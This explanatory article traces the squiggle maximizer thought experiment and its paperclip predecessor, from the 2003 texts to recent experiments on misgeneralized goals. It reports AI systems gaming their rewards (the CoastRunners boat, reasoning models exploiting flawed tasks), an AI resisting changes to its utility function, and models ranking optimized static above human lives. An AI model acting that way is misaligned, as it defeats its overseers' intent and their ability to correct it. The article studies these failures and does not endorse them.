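# Squiggle Maximizers: The Paperclip Example Restated as a Molecular Pattern

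## What is a squiggle maximizer?

A squiggle maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that tries to make as many squiggles as it can. A squiggle is a small physical pattern, such as a molecule of a certain shape, that has no value even on a very broad view of what is valuable. The example comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It restates an older and more famous example, the paperclip maximizer, which tries to make paperclips instead. In both versions the AI is extremely capable and has no ill will toward anyone. It destroys humanity as a side effect, because people and everything they live on consist of matter it can use.

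The standard short account is *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the wiki that the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, shares with the larger forum LessWrong. The entry defines a squiggle maximizer as an AI whose utility function values something that humans would consider almost worthless, such as the number of paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles in the universe. It credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky later said that he meant an AI that acquired a worthless goal through an accident of training, not one that somebody had ordered to make paperclips, as many readers assumed. Not everyone accepts his account of the example's origin.

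### Utility functions and the paperclip formula

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can on average. The words "on average" are there because an agent rarely knows what its acts will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the usual formula for the expected utility of an act $A$:

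$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always picks an act for which this sum is highest.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. The decision therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes' values are, as well as on their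 ranking.

That is why the exact shape of the paperclip maximizer's utility function is worth writing down. In LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, it is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. For a whole history of the universe $h$, in which each paperclip $c$ exists for $t_c$ seconds, that comes to:

$$U_{\text{clip}}(h) = \sum_{c \in h} t_c$$

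One paperclip that lasts a thousand seconds counts the same as a thousand paperclips that last one second each. The billionth paperclip adds as much value as the first, so the AI always wants more. It also prefers a 50% chance of three million paperclips to a guaranteed million (all equally durable), because the gamble yields 1.5 million on average. An agent whose utility grew only as the square root of the number of paperclips would also prefer more to fewer, but it would take the guaranteed million.

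Even an AI that calculates imperfectly will behave this way if, of any two actions whose consequences it has worked out, it prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. Much of the alarming behaviour in the story follows from that preference alone. The AI will look for matter and energy, and it will do whatever science helps it get them. It will also avoid changing its utility function, since a later version with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

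The squiggle maximizer has the same formula as the paperclip maximizer, with squiggles in place of paperclips. The goal likely has a different history, because nobody would ask for squiggles the way a factory owner might conceivably ask for paperclips.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Alignment researchers distinguish two ways an AI can come to pursue something its makers did not want. In outer misalignment, the designers train or instruct the AI to pursue the wrong objective. In inner misalignment, the AI ends up with a goal other than the objective it was trained on.

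*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells an example of the outer kind from a 2016 report by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They wanted an AI that would win races in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and they rewarded it for the game's score. The AI beat the human players' scores without racing, by circling to hit targets that kept reappearing. The reward encouraged this behavior, so the mistake was in the choice of reward.

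Much newer systems behave similarly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a language model can score highly by taking unintended actions. Every model tested exploited the flaw at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning (training by reward on problems that take many steps) substantially raised the rate. These models are harder to classify than the boat because, although the scoring rule in each task was faulty, as in CoastRunners, the models may also have learned during training to seek high scores, which nobody intended.

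The usual example of inner misalignment is an AI agent trained to collect a coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts that the coin always lay in the same place during training. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. The reward was right, since the agent received it for reaching the coin, but the agent had learned something else that earned the same reward throughout training.

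The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which illustrates them with a toy example. An AI learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The training objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A second objective, which gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, would give the same rewards in these mazes, so high reward is no evidence about which objective the AI has learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the AI may head for the doors or for the red objects. If it heads for the red objects, it will still navigate as skillfully as it learned to in training, but toward the wrong goal.

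Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" only for a trained system that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, and the coin agent may likewise have had only a habit of going to that spot, with no goal of reaching it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce competent behaviour of the wrong kind, but much weaker evidence that training produces explicit wrong goals. A squiggle maximizer needs an explicit goal because, in situations unlike any in its training, it has to make new plans that all lead to more squiggles.

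### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is a reply to many people's first reaction to either example, which is that such an intelligent system couldn't have such a stupid goal. The Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one.

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that an agent whose goal is to make paperclips is possible, since an agent can work out how to pursue that goal. The strong form adds that creating an agent with a particular goal involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal, so the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to some fact about itself.

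The entry argues for the strong form of the thesis by imagining that aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble with the job. They could estimate how many paperclips a plan would yield and search for plans that yield more, and they would know to keep growing food in the meantime. An AI that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same questions of fact, so it should be able to do at least as well as an equally intelligent agent working for the money. The thesis does not cover goals that no payment would help anyone achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once.

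The strong form would be false if an AI could keep wanting paperclips only by never noticing how pointless they are, and if that blind spot made it worse at science or planning. It would also be false if some goals were especially hard to keep through repeated self-modification. According to the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it was a serious possibility, though not the most likely one, that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself. Goals about the AI's own sensory inputs might be among them, because those are the goals that retraining can properly check. An AI that cares about molecules in the world would then be harder to produce than the strong form implies. Kind AIs might be harder to produce too, so this possibility isn't reassuring.

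Even if both forms of the thesis are true, they do not make squiggle maximizers likely. The thesis covers only which minds can exist, while the minds people will build depend on how training shapes goals.

### A running example: rings of carbon

"Squiggle" is deliberately vague, but some questions about squiggle maximizers require a specific pattern. So suppose an AI values closed rings of exactly 1,000 carbon atoms.

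The model for its utility function is an older thought experiment about an AI that makes as much diamond as it can. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on Arbital, a former site for explaining mathematics and alignment, defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, and utility as the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. According to LessWrong's *ontology identification*, diamond is appealing because its definition seems crisp, which removes most of the usual difficulty of describing complicated values to a machine. Carbon rings share this advantage and are also useless.

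Call a set of 1,000 carbon atoms a ring if one can list the atoms in an order such that each has a covalent bond to the next, the last has one to the first, and no atom in the set has a bond to any other carbon atom. Let $R(h)$ be the set of all such rings that ever exist in a history $h$, and let $\tau(r)$ be the time for which ring $r$ stays intact, by a clock that travels with it. Then:

$$U_{\text{ring}}(h) = \sum_{r \in R(h)} \tau(r)$$

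The last condition in the definition, no bonds to any other carbon atom, gives the AI a reason to make separate rings. Without it, overlapping loops would count too, and a single sheet of graphite, where each carbon atom has three carbon neighbours, contains an astronomical number of overlapping thousand-atom loops. The AI would fill the universe with graphite. The diamond formula once had an error with much the same result. It gave the number of carbon neighbours as three, which is correct for graphite, instead of four, until a reader of the Arbital article asked about it and got it fixed.

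A gram of carbon contains about $5 \times 10^{22}$ atoms, enough for $5 \times 10^{19}$ rings. An adult human body contains roughly 13 kilograms of carbon, enough for more than $6 \times 10^{23}$ rings. $U_{\text{ring}}$ has no term for the person, so the AI has no reason to leave that carbon where it is unless the person is more useful alive for making rings.

### What the goal is about, and what satisfies it best

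An AI that fills the universe with carbon rings need not have a goal about carbon rings, because a goal's content can differ from its optimum. The content is what the goal is about, as the agent represents it, and the optimum is the state of the world that would best satisfy the goal. The two closely match for the AI with the utility function $U_{\text{ring}}$. Its goal is about what it represents as a "ring of 1,000 carbon atoms", and its best achievable world has as many long-lasting rings as possible.

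Training might leave a second AI with a different goal, which is to maximize the total amount of some quality $V$ in matter. $V$ is a learned score that correlated with reward during training and that people have no word for. It makes no reference to carbon, but of everything the AI knows how to build from a given amount of matter and energy, thousand-atom carbon rings have the highest total $V$, so this AI builds rings too. An observer watching the two AIs could not tell them apart, just as the researchers' reward could not separate "door" from "red" in the training mazes. The difference would appear only if the second AI discovered something with a higher $V$, such as a silicon lattice. It would immediately switch to building that, while the first AI would keep building carbon rings.

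The Alignment Forum's entry on squiggle maximizers gives a more familiar example, taken from Yudkowsky. An AI whose goal is to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, might end up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". People recognise and even like smiles, but they could think about the word "smile" for a long time without realising that tiny faces would best satisfy the goal.

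Both kinds of AI count as squiggle maximizers, since both act to make as many squiggles as they can. The wiki defines a squiggle maximizer as having a utility function that values molecular squiggles, which most naturally describes the kind whose goal is about squiggles. An accident of training could just as easily produce the other kind, and arguments that apply to one often fail for the other.

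An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that designers may also state the agent's goal in those terms. The AI with the utility function $U_{\text{ring}}$ can compare two futures because its ontology contains carbon atoms, which it can count. If it came to accept a deeper physics in which atoms were not basic, or did not appear at all, it would have to work out what, if anything, its goal now referred to.

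Critics have long attacked the paperclip example as a story about a brilliant machine that obeys an absurd order literally. The restatement drops the order, which raises the question of how much of a concession this is to those critics. A second question is whether a goal about a molecular pattern stays well defined as the AI learns more physics.

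## How did the paperclip become a squiggle?

The paperclip maximizer dates from 2003. The squiggle maximizer got its name about twenty years later, after Yudkowsky complained that people had misunderstood the older example. He says he always meant a tiny molecular shape and a goal that nobody chose. Texts from the time support him only in part. The two best-known paperclip passages of 2003 don't mention a factory owner or an order to make paperclips, but they don't mention molecules or training either. The molecular image appears in a 2006 exchange, where the tiny objects are smiley faces.

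### The paperclips of 2003

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote about hostile AIs to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would radically improve human life. Someone had apparently credited such AIs with appealing qualities, and he answered that he would be less disturbed if he expected them to have any of those qualities beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to people only because they judge it with their whole moral make-up. This is an early statement of the orthogonality thesis, and it leaves open how such an AI would acquire its goal.

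In the same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom used paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). He first offered them as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal that a superintelligence might have and would resist any attempt to change. He returned to them when he explained how development could go wrong. The creators might build a superintelligence that served only themselves, or well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals. Such a mistake could produce a superintelligence that wanted to manufacture paperclips and turned first the Earth and then more and more of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

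In Bostrom's example, therefore, the AI builds the factories, and its programmers did not want paperclips. A few lines later, though, he warned people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it. The warning concerned a false utopia, but a reader who remembered it together with the paperclips would already have most of the story in which someone gives an AI an absurd order.

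The conference volume containing Bostrom's paper is dated only by year, so it is hard to say whether he or Yudkowsky wrote about paperclips first. Bostrom was reading Yudkowsky, since he cited two of his other works, but he gave no source for the paperclips.

Another early discussion was about ordinary paperclips. In February 2004, somebody on the SL4 mailing list suggested that a paperclip-making mind might start thinking about what paperclips are for, switch from metal to plastic, and perhaps move on to report covers. The reply, *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, was that none of this matters to a mind that only wants paperclips, and that anyone who wants something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". This advice makes most sense if builders decide what their AI will want. The reply mentions "reinforcement on neural nets" only as an example of an algorithm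 that does not separate an AI's knowledge from its goals. Nobody in the exchange suggests that training could produce the wish for paperclips.

### Tiny smiling faces

The molecular image came out of a long argument between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. The argument had begun by May 2003, two months after the Extropians message, when Yudkowsky (2003) answered Hibbard's criticisms of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky worked at the institute, which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

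In a 2001 paper, Hibbard proposed giving a superintelligence a fixed ability to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and rewarding it for making people happy. Yudkowsky attacked this proposal in a draft chapter on AI and existential risk. He asked whether the AI might count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, and so fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied point by point in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, which quotes Yudkowsky at length.

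Hibbard's main objection was that the scenario was inconsistent, because it imagined a system intelligent enough to rule the world yet too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could tell them apart, since a program can detect that two images differ by comparing them bit by bit. He said the issue was whether the AI would put them in the same class, which the images themselves don't determine.

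He illustrated this with a made-up training set. It has three smiles, which the trainers mark as positive, and twelve other items (dogs, cats, boats and cars), which they mark as negative. Later the AI becomes a superintelligence and meets eighteen new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The trainers want it to accept only the two human smiles, but it might accept all five.

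The narrow rule and the broad one fit the training examples equally well, just as "door" and "red" did in the training mazes. Many other rules also fit. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, there are $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images and $2^{2^{100}}$ ways to sort them into positive and negative. Fifteen labelled examples rule out all but one in 32,768 of those ways, leaving $2^{2^{100}-15}$.

The design of a real learning system makes some of these rules much more likely than others. Yudkowsky argued that the designers have to make the system favor the right rule, and that they cannot do this just by making it more intelligent. He compared the smiley faces to an often-told, poorly documented story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the weather in the photographs happened to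 match the presence of tanks.

Hibbard replied that people overwhelmingly agree about what counts as a human being, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He also complained that Yudkowsky was criticising an idea he had already abandoned. His 2004 paper had replaced the fixed recognition of happiness with recognition that keeps learning from human agreement. Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same flaw, because the AI might count "tiny molecular speakers" chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing with it.

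Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know how people classify smiley faces. But it would still need a reason to act on that knowledge, and Hibbard thought training would supply one by making it value agreement with people. The molecular speakers challenge that assumption, since "agreement" is also a concept the AI has to learn from examples. Neither man had an experiment that could show where a much more capable learner would draw the boundary of such a concept.

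Yudkowsky published the argument in a book chapter in 2008. The main passage appears in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), a LessWrong post that defends Hibbard's side. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI seems to work well throughout its development. Once it is far more intelligent than people and has its own nanotechnology, it can cover the galaxy with tiny faces that it classes as smiles. The programmers learn of the mistake only when the AI has become smarter than they are.

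As with the squiggle maximizer, the object in this example is molecular, nobody asked for it, and it satisfies a goal that came out of training. But the example doesn't fit neatly into either outer or inner misalignment. The recogniser has learned a different rule from the one its trainers intended, much as the coin agent learned to go to a place. The AI that uses the recogniser does what its reward favours, but the reward is wrong, so this part is outer misalignment, like the boat that circled for points.

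### The factory story and Yudkowsky's complaint

Meanwhile, the paperclip example came to be set in a factory. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an AI that manages a factory's production and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom is one of the two people credited with the example, and his book is the best-known written source for the factory version, so careless retelling cannot fully explain the change.

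Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of the thought experiment's origin in a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, published by MIRI as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). Harris asked whether it came from Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky said, though he allowed that it could be Bostrom. Someone had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly started, and if it did start there, Yudkowsky was the first to say "paperclips".

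He recalled answering someone who thought people should not constrain minds smarter than their own, because whatever such minds made would be very worthwhile. He worried that the AI would end up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He said the story became distorted as people passed it on, until it was about an AI in charge of a paperclip factory.

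Yudkowsky had two complaints about the factory version. He said the first artificial general intelligence would come from a laboratory that was trying to build one, where nobody would be "dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He also said the real difficulty was getting an AI to have a particular goal, keep it and carry it out in the world. Paperclips stood for whatever random thing the AI did instead, provided the thing was "worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". The definition of a squiggle follows the same idea.

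A more vivid version circulates as a quotation from Yudkowsky, passed on by Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI. In it, researchers are trying to teach an AI something sensible, perhaps just to obey orders safely. They find and shut down six bad goals but miss a seventh. The AI ends up with a utility function that developed from some measure used in its training, and the best use of matter under that function happens to be a molecular structure shaped roughly like a paperclip. A paperclip maximizer, Yudkowsky concludes, "does not come from a paperclip factory AI". It is unclear where he first published the passage, but he mentions TensorFlow, machine-learning software that Google released in November 2015, so he must have written it more than twelve years after the Extropians message.

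The complaint reached a wider audience on 27 October 2022, when Yudkowsky posted on Twitter that the example had been about inner alignment. When the usual interpretation came up in the conversation that followed, he called it "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and dismissed its lesson as "false and not valuable". This puzzled some readers, who had seen that interpretation in nearly every introduction to AI risk. One asked why he had waited so long to object. He had said much the same to Harris more than four years earlier, but by then the factory story was well established.

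### Renaming the wiki entry

The LessWrong wiki entry changed its name at about this time. A bibliography record dated 2022 still lists it under its old title, "Paperclip maximizer". A copy on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, has the new title and was last edited on 5 April 2023, so the name had changed by then.

Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong site, most likely made the change. The Alignment Forum's edit history lists editors and changes separately, but the order and size of the edits suggest that two were his. In the larger one, he replaced paperclips with squiggles in the definition and added a historical note. According to the note, many people had thought the example was about an AI told to make paperclips, and so about outer misalignment, but it was meant to illustrate inner misalignment.

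Arnold at first stated this as fact. In the smaller edit he changed the wording to "Yudkowsky has since stated", which is more accurate because the evidence for the original intention is what Yudkowsky said later.

The credit for the idea changed too. The old LessWrong wiki had the line "First described by Bostrom (2003)". Arnold's larger edit traced the example to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003, and the smaller one credited Yudkowsky alone, for a message to the Extropians list. The message of 11 March 2003 supports crediting Yudkowsky alone better than it supports the story about conversations, though Bostrom may still have had the idea independently or earlier.

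The renaming was incomplete, and later in the entry the AI still improves its own intelligence to get more paperclips. The entry no longer includes a passage about an AI of roughly human intelligence, which might collect paperclips or earn money to buy them. Buying them would not make sense for molecular squiggles, which nobody sells. The smiling faces are still there, but only in a list of similar thought experiments.

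The Alignment Forum also still has a separate entry called "Paperclip maximizer", by Yudkowsky and others. The paperclip formula comes from that entry, and its definition doesn't involve molecules. So both names remain in use, and "paperclip maximizer" can mean either the literal example or the one Yudkowsky says he intended.

### Was the goal always an accident of training?

The texts of 2003 support Yudkowsky's rejection of the factory story. His own message involves no order or factory, and Bostrom attributed the goal to a programming mistake. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had been answering someone with high hopes for minds smarter than ours, and the message does read like a reply to someone who expected such minds to have attractive qualities.

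The molecular shape has much less support. Yudkowsky gave Harris a sentence about a randomly rolled utility function as his original words, but it is not in the passage that people quote from March 2003. He may have written it in another message or been paraphrasing after fifteen years. By 2006 he was certainly writing about molecular objects that satisfy a badly learned goal, and he could have read that later idea back into the earlier example.

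Yudkowsky could equally well have had the molecular picture in mind in 2003 and left it out. His message was about why an intelligent being might pursue a goal that people find stupid, and ordinary paperclips illustrate that more quickly than molecules do. The word "manufacturing" isn't evidence against this either, since futurists of the time expected advanced AI to build things atom by atom. Bostrom's paper lists molecular manufacturing among the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop. A brief message on another subject is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky had in mind, and only he can report that directly. An earlier text that mentions a molecular paperclip would be better evidence than his memory.

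"Inner alignment" is the hardest part of the claim to assess. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, so Yudkowsky can only have meant the idea behind it. Even his own recollection doesn't quite match that idea, because inner misalignment means that the AI's goal departs from a training objective, and a "randomly rolled" utility function need not do that.

Arbital's page on the word "paperclip" also covers more than inner misalignment. It rejects the story of a foolish order and suggests imagining either an AI that failed to preserve the goal its makers thought they had given it, or one with "a poorly specified value learning rule". The second is a mistake by the designers, so it is closer to outer misalignment. The wiki's historical note therefore describes the example more narrowly than Arbital did. In both accounts, however, the makers wanted something sensible and got an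 AI whose best possible world was full of objects they had never thought of.

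## How could training produce a goal best met by a tiny pattern?

The argument that training could end in squiggles has four steps. First, training selects an AI for how it behaves, and its makers do not choose the goal behind the behaviour. Second, the goal the AI learns matches or nearly matches the intended one on the training cases. Third, a powerful AI looks for whatever meets its goal best, which may be nothing like the training cases. Fourth, if the goal is to have as many instances of something as possible, the AI makes the ones that need the fewest resources and still count, and those are likely to be tiny.

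Someone can accept the early steps of the argument and reject the later ones. Researchers have run many experiments on goals that differ from the intended ones, a few on strange optima, and hardly any on whether those optima would be tiny.

### Training rewards behaviour

A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to make outputs that earned reward more likely. The calculation doesn't depend on why the network produced an output, so two networks that behave alike in training get the same reward even if their goals differ.

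Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training hard on an exact objective does not produce an AI that keeps pursuing that objective in new situations. His main example was human evolution. Natural selection favoured people's ancestors only for passing on their genes, but it produced people who want many other things and who use contraception. He also argued that training can correct an AI's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. A goal that is wrong only outside the training cases causes no mistakes in training, so training can't correct it. He expected abilities to carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does.

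The gap is easy to write down. Let $U$ be the intended utility function, $V$ the learned one, $D$ the set of training situations and $X$ everything that the AI could later bring about. Training is evidence that $V$ and $U$ lead to the same choices in $D$. The AI will aim for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} V(x)$$

and agreement in $D$ puts no lower limit on $U(x^*)$. It doesn't show that $U(x^*)$ is low, either. That depends on which $V$ training tends to produce.

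Small game-playing agents often learn the wrong $V$. The coin agent is the best-known case, and *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts two others. One agent learned to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the upper right corner, and kept going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another learned to open chests with keys in levels that had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, though it could use only half.

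An agent could also do badly in a new level because it is no longer competent there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by scoring agents on the suspected wrong goal, which the researchers had never used in training. In the key game, the test levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake. The researchers concluded that their agents were still competent but pursuing the wrong goal.

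In the largest of these experiments, Brown and Young (2026) studied what kind of wrong goal to expect. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one target throughout, and the other 96 were trained on one target and then another. The researchers then ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, with both objects in the same maze.

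The agents' preferences were fairly orderly, even though nothing in training had told them how to choose between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had left out when fitting the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After training on a second target, agents still had some preference for features of the first, and reversing the order of the targets could change the final preferences a great deal.

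So a learned goal can depend on which features the network picks up most easily and on what it learned first, and a designer who looks only at the final reward sees neither. But every object in these mazes was a coloured shape much like the training targets, so no agent could choose something its trainers would have found bizarre.

Language models also generalise in unintended ways, but people can often recognise the results easily. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments in which further training on one narrow subject, such as harmful advice, cheating to get reward or even unpopular tastes in art, made a model misbehave much more broadly. A generally malicious chatbot is a familiar kind of danger, quite unlike an AI that has no ill will and whose goal is to produce a molecular pattern.

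### Searching beyond the training cases

Reward models give a fairly direct view of a learned optimum. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers, and developers use those scores to train chatbots. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten of these models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and tried every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. Because the search covered every token, it was certain to find each model's highest-scoring one-token answer.

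The highest-scoring words mostly had warm, positive meanings. One of the smaller models gave "LOVE" its top score, 4.56, and other high-scoring words were "felicity", "wonder" and "HOPE".

There are too many longer answers to try one by one, so the researchers began with a string of filler and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score. For the same model and question, the best short answers they found were "LIFE" and "LOVE" with asterisks attached, which scored about 9.4 and 9.0. Asterisks are a code for bold type, so formatting roughly doubled the score of the best word. Without the one-word limit, the search found a string that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

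The models also differed in what they ranked best among more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Five of the ten ranked unconditional love first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Developers might well have treated these models as interchangeable, since all had learned to stand in for human preferences.

As the search widened, the highest-scoring strings moved away from anything a person would write, as the third step of the argument predicts. But they did not move very far, since they are still about love and life. A reward model is only the training signal, so a flaw in it is a case of outer misalignment. The chatbot may learn something other than what the reward model rewards.

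Other researchers have measured the preferences of the chatbots. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models repeated choices between two written outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then fitted a utility function in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean, $m$, with variance $v$. For two outcomes, $x$ and $y$, the gap between the means matters relative to their combined spread:

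$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The model's chance of preferring $x$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $d$. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the outcome with the higher mean about 84% of the time. Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

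A list of 500 outcomes written by people cannot include one that nobody has thought of. To get around this, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where Mazeika also works, searched for the inputs that language models would prefer to anything else, as described in its 2026 paper *AI Wellbeing*. For one model, the search produced a list of comforts, including sunlight through leaves, children's laughter and newly baked bread. In contrived choices, models picked such text over saving a human life.

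*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a guide to the research, explains that the images began as random noise. The search adjusted their pixels over 500 steps, each time in the direction that raised the model's preference. For one model, the score started at about −2, passed the best natural image's score after about 75 steps and levelled off near 4.5. The final images still look like static to a person. Models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces or a Buddha, and ranked them above at least 97% of 644 written descriptions, and even above a cure for cancer.

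The guide also reports a test of whether the models would seek out the images. A model had four unlabelled options, one of which produced the optimized images. After trying each option once, it could choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the optimized images 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for people to see can make a network mislabel a picture. The new images make a model prefer them more instead of changing a label, which makes them the closest thing to squiggles in these experiments. They are worthless to people and nobody asked for them, yet some models prefer them to the end of world hunger. They also show that a goal's content can differ from its optimum. Judging by the models' descriptions, the goal is about kittens and babies, but the images that best satisfy it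 look like static.

These images differ from squiggles in other ways. The researchers searched for them, and the models only chose among the results. A model may also have mistaken the static for kittens, which a much more capable AI would not do. Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard applies here too, because an AI can know that two things differ and still count both as what it wants. But we can't tell from the experiment whether a model confused the two or knew the difference and counted both. The experiment also didn't favour small or numerous patterns, since every image was 256 by 256 pixels.

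An image optimized for one model had little or no effect on another. This fits the idea that the optimum depends on chance details of training and cannot be guessed from another model's optimum.

The *ML Safety Newsletter*'s *AI Wellbeing* calls many of these preferences alien to human values. Some models would accept a large-scale nuclear war to avoid seeing an image that the researchers had optimized to be unpleasant. But the text results suggest that models can have familiar likes and weigh them very strangely. People also enjoy cosy afternoons, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #72* reports that language models ranked one above curing cancer.

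It is also unclear how far these preferences are goals. The philosopher Jeff Sebo says in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) that a model might be expressing actual feelings or playing a character, by representing how a helpful assistant would feel. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) raises the same problem about role-play. It also describes the best evidence that something inside the models corresponds to their choices. In twelve models, researchers used a simple linear formula to estimate the utility of a past conversation from the network's internal activity. The estimates predicted choices almost as well as a utility function fitted to the choices themselves (82.9% against 84.6%). A squiggle maximizer would have to go much further, using such a score to plan over long periods and in situations nobody had trained it for.

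The AI would also have to search for the highest score it could find, and an agent can care about something without doing that. A father who loves his daughter does not look for the object that would set off the strongest feeling of fatherly love, and if he heard of such an object, he would have no particular wish to own it. His love affects which plans he thinks of, and finding that object is not among them. An AI might work similarly, with a learned concept of happiness that guides its plans but is not a score to maximize. The third step of the argument is strongest for an AI that compares a vast range of possible worlds and picks the one with the highest $V$.

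### The cheapest instance that still counts

Suppose an AI does search this way, and its goal gives one point for anything it classes as a loop. A one-gram paperclip counts, and so does a ring of 1,000 carbon atoms. The ring has a mass of only about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ grams, so a gram of rings would score $5 \times 10^{19}$ points and the paperclip only one, a difference that no improvement in paperclip design could make up. Paperclips are mostly iron, so to make the rings the AI would need carbon from elsewhere or a way to turn iron into carbon.

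The result depends on how an instance's score grows with its size. Suppose the AI has $N$ atoms and makes objects of $k$ atoms each, and that each object scores $k^a$ points. There are $N/k$ objects, so the total is

$$\frac{N}{k} \cdot k^a = N k^{a-1}$$

If every object scores the same, $a$ is 0 and the smallest object that counts is best. Small objects are still best when larger ones score more, as long as $a$ is below 1. For example, if the score is the square root of the number of atoms ($a = 0.5$), a gram of carbon made into thousand-atom objects scores about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$, while the same gram in one piece scores about $2.2 \times 10^{11}$. Size makes no difference when $a$ is 1, and above 1 the AI prefers one giant object.

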